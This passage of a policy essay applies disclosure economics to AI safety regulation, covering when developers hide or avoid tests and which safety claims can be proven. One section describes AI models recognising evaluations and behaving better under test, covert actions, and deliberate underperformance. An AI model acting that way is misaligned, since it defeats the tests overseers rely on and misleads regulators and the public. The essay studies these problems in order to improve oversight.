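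Commitment can also help if developers don't all want the highest possible estimate. Hart and colleagues change the dean's problem so that half the professors are worth 60 and have no evidence, while the other half are worth 30 and can prove it. The second group wants a salary as close as possible to 50, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, nobody reveals anything and the dean pays everyone 45. If he commits to paying 36 for bad evidence and 65 for silence, professors with bad evidence reveal it, because 36 is closer to 50 than 65 is. The dean's average squared error falls from 225 to 30.5. Without a binding commitment, he would cut the 65 to 60, and professors with bad evidence would hide it again.

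Audits create a more practical need for commitment. Ben-Porath and colleagues consider a receiver who can pay to check what senders claim. If the threat of a check keeps senders truthful, the receiver expects its checks to find nothing and would rather not pay for them. Senders who foresee this will stop telling the truth. A regulator whose budget or governing law requires it to audit will therefore deter more concealment than one that reads each report and then decides whether an audit seems worthwhile.

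A regulator might also schedule an earlier report, before developers have finished testing. Developers could be reluctant to show early progress, because it would lead the regulator to expect more evidence later. Rappoport finds that an early report is useless to every receiver exactly when the evidence reveals the order in which the sender gathered it. For instance, results from a prototype's performance test show that the sender built the prototype first. Developers can run many AI tests in any order, so an early report could help some regulators, depending on their aims and what they already believe.

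All the results against commitment assume the developer's evidence is fixed. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) identifies this as a difference between its model and the work that began with Glazer and Rubinstein. In its model, the sender starts out uninformed and privately chooses which experiments to run and which results to show. A rule announced before testing can influence the choice of experiments, so it may matter even when it would have no effect on a developer that already has its results.

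## Does a duty to disclose make developers test less?

Dogwood has no escape result because it never ran the test. In the models so far, chance mostly determines whether a developer has a result. But developers can usually choose whether to test, and disclosure rules affect that choice. A developer that must report whatever it finds can still avoid reporting a bad result by not running the test.

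### What a test is worth to a developer that can hide the result

Suppose a developer doesn't yet know its model's safety level *v* and can pay for a test that reveals and proves it. If it skips the test, it stays silent and the regulator estimates *v* at *a*. A strategic developer that tests publishes only results above *a*, so the estimate never falls below *a*. The developer has a 1 − *a* chance of such a result, which raises the estimate by (1 − *a*)/2 on average. The test is therefore worth (1 − *a*)²/2 to a strategic developer. A candid developer publishes every result, so the estimate after testing averages ½ and the developer gains only ½ − *a*.

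Both gains depend on how many developers the regulator believes have tested. The figures below are calculated from the running example, assuming all the other developers are strategic. They are not published estimates.

| Developers expected to test | Reading of silence, *a* | Strategic developer's gain from testing | Candid developer's gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0 |
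| 50% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose the test costs 0.22, measured on the same scale as the estimate. If the regulator expects nobody to test, it reads silence as 0.5, and strategic developers don't test because the test is worth only 0.125 to them. If it expects everybody to test, it reads silence as 0, and they all test. Either expectation proves correct at any cost between 0.125 and 0.5. At 0.22, the tipping point is about three quarters of developers testing. Pavan and Tirole (2023), in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, use the term "expectation conformity" for a similar tendency of parties to a contract to gather as much information as others expect of them.

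If the test costs less than 0.125, strategic developers run it whatever the regulator expects. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found something similar for sellers who can test their products' quality. Sellers test and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary but might not test if it is mandatory, which the paper calls paradoxical. When developers are free to hide bad results, the regulator suspects those who report nothing, and a developer can escape that suspicion only by testing and reporting a good result.

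Developers as a group may gain nothing from the extra testing. When they all test at a cost of 0.22, their estimates still average 0.5, the same as if nobody had tested. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should have to disclose. An AI regulator might still value the extra testing, because it reduces the regulator's expected loss from 0.083 to zero and could reveal a dangerous model.

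### When developers must report every result

If the law requires developers to report every result and the regulator can enforce this perfectly, silence proves that a developer ran no test. The regulator's estimate for a silent developer is then 0.5. Testing also leads to an estimate of 0.5 on average, so developers gain nothing from it and will not pay anything for a test. Every strategic developer would have run a test costing 0.1 if it could hide the result, but none will run it under this law. The law therefore raises the regulator's expected loss from zero to 0.083.

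The same thing happens without a law if every developer is candid and cares only about the regulator's estimate. In practice, a candid developer would probably have other reasons to test, such as wanting to know whether its model is dangerous.

The gain is exactly zero because developers in the example value every increase in the estimate equally. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. Under a duty to disclose, testing is still worth something to these firms because they can adjust their prices to what they learn. If demand is linear, it is worth half as much to the firm as to society. But testing is always worth less to the firm than under voluntary disclosure, because a firm that tests can no longer hide a bad result, and one that doesn't test is no longer suspected of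 hiding one.

Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A duty to disclose gives consumers everything the firms know and lets them judge untested products correctly. Voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, and some of them publish good results that would otherwise not exist.

The running example shows this trade-off if testing costs differ between developers. Suppose these costs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.6 and every developer is strategic. If developers may hide results, about 24% of them test, and roughly half of those publish. The regulator's expected loss is then 0.072, slightly lower than the 0.083 under a duty to disclose, even though 11% of developers hide a bad result.

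How the regulator treats untested models can matter more than any of this. Suppose again that it can only allow or block a model and that developers must report every result. With a bar of 0.4, the regulator allows untested models, because they average 0.5. Testing would give a developer a 40% chance of being blocked, so the developer would refuse even a free test. With a bar of 0.6, the regulator blocks untested models, and testing gives the developer its only chance of approval, which is 40%. A duty to disclose therefore discourages testing most when untested models are allowed by default, as they mostly are under current law.

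Developers can also use test results to improve their models. If a developer could raise any model below 0.4 to 0.4 at no cost before reporting, a test would be worth 0.08 even under a duty to disclose.

Liability may give developers another reason to test. Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, a duty to disclose makes no difference because customers expect full compensation and don't need the information. Firms still gain from knowing the risk. This reasoning is weaker for catastrophic risks from AI, since the damage could exceed what a developer can pay. Under a negligence rule, firms that take proper care pay nothing, so a duty to disclose discourages testing as much as it would without liability.

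Weak enforcement doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the risk of discovery lowers a developer's payoff from concealment by 0.2 on average. If the regulator treats silence as a result of 0.5, the developer publishes results above 0.3 and hides the rest, and a test is worth 0.045 to it, down from 0.125 without the law. The law makes testing much less attractive without bringing out the worst results. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can find out, at least sometimes, whether a firm has information, and they point to its power to compel testimony under oath.

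A regulator that can demand answers may create a duty to disclose without meaning to. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, observe that a seller's right to stay silent means little if a buyer can ask "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the law requires a truthful answer. The European Commission can ask developers such questions under Article 91. A developer that expects them has some reason to avoid tests that could produce bad news.

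### Developers that suspect bad news

In the calculations above, developers know nothing about their own models before testing. Bar-Gill and Porat consider a homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects there is water under the foundations. She could hire a surveyor, but would have to show buyers the report. If she doesn't hire one, buyers can't distinguish her from owners with no particular reason to worry.

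Suppose AI developers similarly know whether their model is in the safer half or the less safe half, but can't prove it without a test. The test costs 0.1, and they must report the result. Developers in the safer half expect a result of 0.75, so they test. The others expect 0.25. Once the safer half has tested, the regulator rates any developer that reports no result at 0.25, so the others gain nothing from a test and don't pay for one.

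A developer's silence suggests that its model is less safe, even though no developer has concealed a result. The regulator never learns which of the less safe models are the most dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell note that when firms have different expectations about their products, consumers expect more harm than average from a firm that decides not to test. The regulator should read Dogwood's silence the same way if Dogwood could easily have run the escape test.

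Bar-Gill and Porat explain that Shavell's support for mandatory disclosure depends on buyers and sellers knowing equally little before anyone investigates. When sellers know more, the duty can lead owners of good assets to investigate unnecessarily and owners of bad ones to investigate too little. Too little investigation is most harmful when bad news would have led someone to fix the problem. Letting sellers hide the results increases investigation, but it helps only if this leads someone to act. A seller might repair the fault before the sale, or a buyer might take precautions because the seller is silent.

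They also propose a compromise in which sellers must disclose what they know, but only after the contract is signed. This gives sellers more reason to investigate than a duty to disclose before the sale would, and the buyer still learns of any problems the seller found. It would suit AI only where learning about a danger after release is soon enough.

These models show that developers can have a motive to avoid tests, but not how often AI developers act on it. Internal legal advice against running a particular test would be stronger evidence that they do, as would a test disappearing from several companies' reports when a disclosure duty took effect. But developers also drop tests that have become too easy or too expensive, so a disappearance could have another explanation.

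### What a duty to test leaves open

A duty to disclose therefore needs a duty to test. If every developer must run the test and report the result, the regulator learns every *v*. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be mandatory if the government can perfectly control how firms acquire information, but they doubt that regulators know enough to exercise that control.

Their examples are American rules for bicycles and mattresses. Manufacturers must test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider, but don't have to test them with a heavier rider or test how long the brake cables last. They must expose mattresses to a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic. A duty to test covers only what the regulator thought to specify, and a duty to disclose still discourages firms from testing for anything else.

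The EU's AI Act sets out duties to test and to disclose in outline, but developers design much of the evaluation themselves. In California, a large developer whose own framework calls for fewer tests has to run and report fewer of them.

Even when the law names a test, the developer has many choices about how to run it. Suppose the law requires Dogwood to run the escape test 100 times. Dogwood could give its model ten minutes per attempt instead of ten hours, withhold the software tools that an attacker would use, or test an early version that is less capable than the one it releases. It might see 3 escapes instead of 30 and report all of them. Dogwood would have met its duties to test and to disclose, but the regulator would learn little about what the model can do when someone tries hard to bring out its abilities.

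A regulator could also penalize skipping a test by announcing how it will treat untested models. If it promises to treat them as having a safety level of 0.2, testing is worth 0.3 to developers even when they must report every result. All developers will then run any test that costs less than 0.3, and the regulator never has to carry out the threat. But it must bind itself in advance, because if it did encounter an untested model, its best estimate of the model's safety would be 0.5. Commitment therefore helps here, although it made no difference once developers had their results.

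### Choosing what not to learn

A developer that reports everything it knows can still influence the regulator by choosing a test that limits what the developer learns. In *Covert learning and disclosure*, Escudé (2026) analyzes a sender who can run any test in secret and at no cost. The rules of the game determine what the sender can prove about its findings, but it can't prove how it obtained them.

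His main example translates easily to AI. Suppose a model is either safe or unsafe, with a 25% chance of being safe. The regulator blocks the model if that chance is below 40%, allows a restricted release if it is at least 40%, and allows a full release if it is at least 80%. A restricted release is worth 1 to the developer, and a full release is worth 3. The developer can either say nothing or show a certificate proving that, given its test result, the chance is at least 50%.

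If the regulator could see which test the developer chose, the developer would pick one that passes every safe model and just enough unsafe ones that a passing model has an 80% chance of being safe. Its model would pass 31% of the time and then get a full release, for an expected payoff of 0.94.

In secret, the developer would be tempted to switch to an easier test, because its model would pass more often and the certificate would look the same. The regulator anticipates this and treats a certified model as only 50% likely to be safe, which is all the certificate proves. In equilibrium, the developer uses a test that passes every safe model and one in three unsafe ones. It earns the certificate, and with it a restricted release, half the time. Its expected payoff is 0.5, which is lower than it would be without secrecy.

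The regulator ends up knowing everything the developer knows. Escudé proves this for every equilibrium in which the sender's messages affect the sender's payoff. As in unraveling, the regulator is right to assume the worst, here because the developer has chosen a test that makes the worst case true. In an earlier version, Escudé (2024) calls such a sender "selectively ignorant" because it influences the receiver through what it chooses not to learn, without deceiving the receiver about what it found.

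A duty to report exactly what the test showed would not necessarily give the regulator the best information. In the example, the developer could go back to the test it would have chosen in public. It would then get a full release 31% of the time, and one in five fully released models would be unsafe. Escudé finds that the regulator learns most if the only claim a developer can prove is that its model is certainly safe. The developer then has reason to find out everything, because it cannot aim to prove a weaker claim, and only the 25% of models that are safe get a full release.

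When a developer wants the highest possible estimate and can always claim to have learned nothing, Escudé's regulator reads silence as the worst case, as in the last row of the table. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) reach a related result in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*. They study sellers who choose which costly test to run, and find that in equilibrium the sellers' choices of what to test and what to disclose minimize the value that buyers infer from silence. They also expect simple pass-or-fail tests to dominate such markets, and find that a planner could get better information and reduce wasteful testing by raising the standard for a pass.

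Escudé's result holds only if the developer can prove something that improves its position. If the model's initial chance of being safe were 45%, the model would already qualify for a restricted release, and the 50% certificate would add nothing. There would then be an equilibrium in which the developer learns nothing, and no other equilibrium would be better for the developer. This could easily happen under a regulator that already allows most models.

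The result also depends on the test being free, secret and adjustable to any degree of difficulty. Real safety tests are expensive, and a developer can't choose exactly how many unsafe models will pass. Escudé also assumes only two possible states, so making a test easier never makes good news less likely, though it might if there were several kinds of danger. If the developer could prove which test it ran, for instance by registering it beforehand, it could no longer secretly switch to an easier one. Secrecy seems the closest of these assumptions to current practice, since regulators usually see only the report.

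## Which safety claims can a developer actually prove?

In the examples so far, a developer that had run a test could usually prove its model's safety level *v*. Real safety tests rarely provide such proof, and none exists for several of the claims regulators care about most.

### Showing that a model can, and that it cannot

Alder can prove that its model can escape from a sealed environment by letting it escape while the regulator watches. A model without this ability could not escape.

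Now take another developer, Hazel, whose model never escaped in 100 attempts. Hazel can prove that result for the conditions tested, but this leaves two gaps. The first is statistical. A model that escapes in 3% of attempts will get through 100 of them without escaping about one time in 20. More testing narrows this gap. To have the same chance of getting through 1,000 attempts without escaping, a model would need an escape rate of only about 0.3%.

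The second gap is between the attempts Hazel made and the best attempt anyone could make. Someone with better tools, more time or a cleverer prompt might get the model out on the first try. Repeating the same weak attempt a million times would not rule this out.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what must be true before a model's failure on tests can support a claim that it lacks a dangerous ability. The testers must have thought of every relevant way the model could do harm. They must also have chosen good proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that stand in for a real attack. Failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the model could not carry out the attack without being able to do the task. Finally, the testers must have drawn out everything the model can do.

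Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. A developer can give its testers a version of the model without safety training and let them train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. If well-equipped experts fail to get dangerous help from the model, attackers with less access will probably fail too. For harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, testers can't compare themselves with human attackers. They would have to find the limit of the model's abilities, and the model might deliberately underperform. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions in that case.

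Developers can therefore prove that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can prove that it lacks one. Unraveling requires the reverse, because safer developers must be able to prove something that less safe ones can't. Hazel would like to prove that its model is safe but can't, and Alder would gain nothing by proving that its own is dangerous, though it could. If this were the only kind of evidence, strategic developers would publish none of it.

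Completeness is also a claim about absence, so Hazel can't prove that either unless someone outside the company kept a record of its tests.

### What outsiders can check

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury assessed whether an outsider could verify 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only what the developer had released with each claim. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable under a six-criterion rubric. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and missing access to the context of the evaluation.

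The figure is a rough guide because Chaudhury designed the rubric and presents the audit as a proof of concept. It covers claims about performance and reliability as well as safety. A claim that fails the rubric may still be true, and a regulator with access to confidential documents could check more claims. Developers could fix the first two problems by writing more carefully, but a precise account of Hazel's 100 attempts would still prove only that the model failed 100 times.

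Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, that the most consequential claims are the hardest to reproduce. They distinguish descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, from normative ones, such as the claim that a model is safe enough to release. To check that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, a reader needs the scoring rules, the exact model version and the prompts, which developers often withhold. To check a claim that outside testers found a model gave no serious help with weapons of mass destruction, a reader needs the testers' procedure and the reason for the threshold they used, and developers almost never publish either.

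This pattern is Vishwarupe and colleagues' own assessment, not a count from a sample of claims. Their main example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which they chose because they consider its disclosure the most cooperative so far. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies published evaluations. Yet Anthropic redacted important parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders still can't reproduce the safety results.

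They also propose a rule for evidence that a developer can't show even in confidence. The developer may mention it as background, but may not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold. Under this rule, Hazel would have to replace "our model cannot escape" with a weaker claim about who tried, with what tools and for how long, which Hazel may be able to prove.

### Whether the tested model is the released one

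A developer can change a model after testing it, or change the filters and hidden instructions around it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine companies that sell access to their own models publish about such changes. One researcher scored each company, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores.

| What the company provides | Companies, out of nine |
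|---|---|
| Dated or numbered versions of its models | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| The fixed version that produced the safety results | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the model answering them is the one in the safety report | 0 |

It can be hard to match a published safety result to the model that customers use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which dated version produced them, while customers could request a version dated 7 August 2025. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Even an unchanged model can behave differently on different services, because Microsoft's Azure by default adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not have.

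Anthropic came closest to linking its results to a released model. It states that it evaluated the final version of Opus 4.7. However, some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards, so they don't describe the released model exactly. Still, the highest figure is the cautious one to report to a regulator worried about what the model can do.

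Companies could make it possible to prove which model is running, though not that a model lacks an ability. Replicate, which hosts models for other developers, labels each version with a code computed from its contents. An evaluator who writes down the code during a test can later confirm that the same version is running. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that whether evaluators can make this check depends mostly on what companies choose to expose.

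Outsiders could instead repeat the tests on the released model, but six of the nine companies have terms that might prevent this. Only Cohere's terms explicitly mention benchmarking. The other five restrict using their services for competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall count them because that restriction could cover benchmarking. The study covers only what is publicly available, so a regulator with legal powers may be able to learn more.

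### Models that recognise tests

Even if a regulator knows exactly which model a developer tested, it still needs to know whether the model behaves the same way in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. That software was designed to do this, but an AI model might learn to do something similar without its developer's knowledge, in which case even a candid developer would publish misleading results.

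Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families studied, the newest model did best. But the researchers asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often models consider the question unprompted or whether the answer affects what they do.

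Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when its reasoning mentions being tested. When Apollo Research inserted speculation about being tested into o3's reasoning, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link such remarks to more refusals and inflated safety scores, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which they made little difference. A regulator therefore can't mark every score down by a standard amount. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

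An example from Kovařík and colleagues shows why more tests are not a reliable solution. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developer did not intend, and that a misaligned model misbehaves in 1% of tasks. If the model passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000.

This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. If every misaligned model could recognise tests and behave well in them, the chance would stay at 50%. If only one in ten could, 1,000 clean tests would reduce the chance to 9%, and a million more would not reduce it further.

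### When the regulator has only the developer's word

Suppose a regulator approves a model only if it is at least 80% sure that the model is safe. Half of all models are safe, and each developer knows whether its own model is safe but can't prove it. Candid developers say what they know, while strategic developers all say "safe" whatever they found. If claims had to be provable, strategic developers could withhold bad results but couldn't misreport them.

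If half of 100 developers are candid, all 50 with safe models say "safe". So do the 25 strategic developers with unsafe models, while the other 25 admit that theirs are unsafe. Of the 75 models whose developers say "safe", 50 are safe, or 67%. The regulator therefore approves none of them. For any candid share *c*,

chance that a model is safe, given that its developer says so = 0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − *c*)] = 1 / (2 − *c*)

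This reaches 80% when *c* is 0.75. The last column of the table shows what would happen if developers with safe models could prove that their models are safe. All of them would do so, and the regulator would approve exactly those models.

| Candid share, *c* | Confidence after "safe" | Models approved if claims are unprovable | Models approved if safety is provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
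| 0.5 | 67% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.74 | 79% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

As the share of candid developers rises, the regulator's confidence in a safety claim rises gradually, but the share of models it approves jumps from zero to 62.5% when the candid share reaches 75%. Just below that threshold, a candid developer can't get a safe model approved because too many other developers would make the same claim falsely. One in five models approved at the threshold is unsafe. In an industry of 12 developers, nine would have to be candid for the regulator to approve any models. If the regulator learned that one of the nine had become strategic, its confidence would fall to 75% and it would approve none.

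The share of developers who must be candid depends on the stakes and on how common safe models are. A regulator that had to be 95% sure would need about 95% of developers to be candid. If only 30% of models were safe, a regulator that had to be 80% sure would need 89% of developers to be candid.

Without a bar, the candid share has a gradual effect, but it still matters much more for claims developers can only state than for claims they can prove. In the running example, suppose every developer knows its exact safety level between 0 and 1. If all of them can prove it, unraveling brings the regulator's expected loss to zero even when none are candid. If they can only state it, the loss is 0.083 when none are candid, 0.057 when half are and 0.032 when 80% are.

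When half of developers are candid, strategic developers spread their claims over all levels above 0.59, in proportions that lead the regulator to estimate 0.59 for every such claim. If they all claimed 1, the regulator would discount that claim so heavily that a slightly lower one would get a higher estimate. A candid developer at 0.9 therefore gets an estimate of only 0.59. When results were provable, candor hurt a developer only if its result was bad. Without proof, a candid developer with a good result is also underestimated.

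*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies the same kind of cliff. In its example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. With some probability, the bank is independent and reports as planned. Otherwise, the leader chooses what the report says. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm makes a large investment only if at least 75% sure that the economy is good.

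By the formula above, the bank must be independent with a probability of at least two thirds. At exactly two thirds, the leader can get an average investment of 4/3, where a small investment counts as 1 and a large one as 2. Just below two thirds, the most the leader can get is 1. Lipnowski and colleagues call this drop a "collapse of trust". They prove that it happens for some starting belief and some level of independence whenever there is a truth the sender would rather not reveal.

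For AI, the bank could stand for a company's own safety team, and the candid share for the chance that the team's findings reach the report without management interfering. The regulator would then face the same cliff with a single company.

Some distrust can also make reports more informative. If the firm trusts the bank completely, the leader orders a report that is right only 75% of the time, and the firm earns no more than it would without a report. If the bank has a two-thirds chance of being independent, the leader has to order a perfectly accurate report to be believed, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

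The regulator in the 80% example would not gain this way. If it trusted a company's safety team completely, the company would choose a test that one in four unsafe models pass, so that a passing model had exactly an 80% chance of being safe. If there were a 10% chance of interference, the company would choose a stricter test that only one in six unsafe models pass. The stricter test would exactly offset the interference, and the regulator would still be 80% sure that a passing model was safe.

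### When exaggeration has a price

A developer can make most false claims, but it risks a fine if it exaggerates, it may have to falsify records, and its staff may dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) shows that when lying has such drawbacks, almost every sender exaggerates and the receiver discounts what it hears.

Kartik's method can be adapted to the running example. Suppose every developer is strategic and knows its level *v*, and that claiming a level of *x* costs it *L*(*x* − *v*)². Large lies are then much more expensive than small ones. Where developers at different levels make different claims, the regulator can work out each developer's true level from its claim. A developer could still claim slightly more to pass for a slightly safer one, so in equilibrium the extra cost must cancel the gain:

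2*L*(*x* − *v*) × (increase in *x* for each unit of *v*) = 1

Except near the bottom of the scale, claims rise almost one for one with *v*, so developers exaggerate by about 1/(2*L*). If *L* is 5, a developer whose *v* is 0.5 claims about 0.6, and the regulator correctly estimates 0.5. The developer gains nothing from exaggerating, but if it claimed 0.5, the regulator would estimate 0.4. The regulator would underestimate a rare candid developer in the same way.

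Nobody can claim more than 1, so the safest developers have no room left to exaggerate and all make the same claim. The figures below use this version of the model.

| Cost of lying, *L* | Developers that all claim the top level | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | all | 0.083 |
| 1 | those above 0.30 | 0.028 |
| 2 | those above 0.60 | 0.005 |
| 5 | those above 0.84 | 0.0004 |

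When *L* is 0.5, the penalty for the biggest possible lie is half the biggest possible gain in the regulator's estimate, and the regulator learns nothing. When *L* is 5, the regulator learns almost everything, although nearly every report is false if read literally, but it can't tell the very safest models apart. As the penalty grows without limit, claims approach the truth, and the outcome becomes the one Grossman and Milgrom found for senders that cannot lie.

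Kartik also lets senders stay silent without penalty. In the equilibrium he describes, the receiver assumes the worst about a silent sender, so senders still make the same exaggerated claims. Like unraveling, this result depends on the receiver knowing that the sender has the information.

### Does legal liability make claims provable?

Penalties for lying are one of the original justifications for assuming that senders can't lie. Kartik quotes Milgrom and Roberts's argument that penalties for perjury and false advertising can be "sufficiently sure and heavy that false reporting never pays". If the law punished developers' false statements that surely and heavily, a regulator could treat a developer's statement as proven.

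The less likely a penalty is, the larger it must be to deter lying. If one lie in ten is discovered, the penalty must be more than ten times what the developer gains by lying. But imposing a penalty also requires proof that the statement was false and, under many rules, that the developer knew or should have known it was. This is much easier to prove for some safety claims than for others.

| Claim | What could show that it was false | How far liability helps |
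|---|---|---|
| "The model escaped in 3 of 100 attempts" | logs or testimony from staff | a lot, if the records survive |
| "We released the version we tested" | records of versions and changes | a lot, if "version" includes filters and instructions |
| "We have reported every escape test we ran" | logs of another test or a former employee | somewhat, since investigators may not know what to look for |
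| "The model cannot escape" | an escape | little, if the developer believed the claim |
| "The model will behave in use as it did in tests" | misbehaviour in use | little, for the same reason |
| "The remaining risk is acceptable" | perhaps nothing, without an agreed standard | very little |

Liability works best for claims about what the developer did. The developer knows whether these claims are true when it makes them, and its files usually contain the evidence. Heavy penalties could therefore deter Birch from reporting 3 escapes when it saw 30. They could also deter Cedar from leaving out results if it had to state that it had reported every escape test, because any omission would make that statement false.

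Claims about what a model can't or won't do are different, because the developer may not know whether they are true. An honest developer needs the protection that California gives to reasonable statements made in good faith, but a developer that stopped testing early and found no problems might get it too. A large penalty for knowingly false claims of safety could encourage developers to test less thoroughly, since a developer that has never seen its model escape can more easily say in good faith that it won't.

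Vague claims are also hard to punish because a court can't easily find that a risk was not "acceptable" if nobody has defined the word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds no universally accepted set of criteria for auditing the most advanced systems. For the worst risks, the catastrophe itself might be what proves a claim false, and a penalty would then come too late.

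## Do readers and firms behave as the models predict?

The models in the last few sections give exact rules for reading a developer's silence, but they assume that developers and regulators reason several steps ahead about each other's behavior. Unraveling, in particular, depends on readers assuming the worst when a developer is silent. If readers are more generous, developers with poor results can gain by hiding them. Economists have tested this with paid volunteers in laboratories and with products whose true quality they could check later.

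### Senders hide bad news and readers are too generous

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the prediction with a simple game. A sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and senders earn more when the guess is high. Senders can't lie. Receivers know that the sender has seen the number, so the tested share *q* is 1. In equilibrium, senders should show every number above 1, and receivers should read silence as 1.

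In the experiment, senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about withheld numbers unless they got repeated feedback.

Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld. A sender with a 2 loses nothing by hiding it if receivers respond to silence by guessing 2 or more. The senders who kept quiet were therefore mostly responding sensibly to receivers' mistakes. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, similarly summarize earlier research as showing that receivers are naive about what senders withhold and that unraveling fails as a result.

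### How a generous reader encourages concealment

The running example shows how much a generous reading can matter. Suppose every developer has a result and all are strategic, but the regulator starts from 0.5, the average for all models, and corrects only halfway toward the true average of the silent ones. If developers below a threshold *t* stay silent, their true average is *t*/2, and the developer at the threshold is indifferent when

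*t* = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × *t*/2

This gives *t* = 1/3. A third of developers conceal their results, and the regulator rates them at 0.33 although they average 0.17. The other rows come from the same calculation with larger or smaller corrections.

| How far the regulator corrects | Developers that conceal | Reading of silence | True average of silent models | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
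| all the way | none above 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| three quarters | 20% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| half | 33% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.012 |
| a quarter | 43% | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.026 |
| not at all | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.042 |

The regulator's generosity toward silent developers does harm only because developers respond to it by withholding results. If they disclosed everything regardless, no developer would be silent and the generosity would have no effect. Generosity also brings back the penalty on candor. With a half correction, Cedar gets 0.33 by hiding a result of 0.2 that Alder would publish.

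Generosity does less harm when many developers have not run the test. If *q* is 0.75, a regulator that corrects only halfway raises the share of developers concealing results from 25% to 31%, and its own expected loss from 0.037 to 0.041. So a regulator should worry most about being too generous when it knows that the developer ran the test.

### Vague claims

Developers can often report an imprecise result instead of an exact one or none at all. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) studied senders who could disclose any range of values that contained their true one. It predicts that a sender facing a possibly naive receiver will disclose a range from the true value to the best possible one. A developer whose model is at 0.55 would claim "0.55 or above". A skeptical reader would take this as 0.55, while a naive one might assume the middle of the range, about 0.78.

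If a regulator bans vague claims, some developers who would have made one will say nothing instead. A summary of the project for a seminar at CREED, an experimental economics group in Amsterdam, reports that both the theory and the experiment support this. Requiring precise messages helped naive receivers and improved the flow of information overall, but it hurt sophisticated receivers.

The running example can reproduce this pattern. Suppose every developer has a result, half the readers are naive, and developers care about the average estimate across all readers. If vague claims are allowed, every developer claims "my level or above". Skeptical readers learn each developer's level from this claim. Naive readers overestimate so much that their expected loss is 0.083, the same as if they had seen no reports.

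If developers must give an exact figure or say nothing, those below 0.33 say nothing, because naive readers will rate them at 0.5. The naive readers' loss falls to 0.040, and the skeptical readers' loss rises from zero to 0.003. In this example, the rule protects other readers a good deal while adding very little to an expert regulator's loss. That tradeoff seems reasonable, since companies write system cards for customers and journalists as well as regulators.

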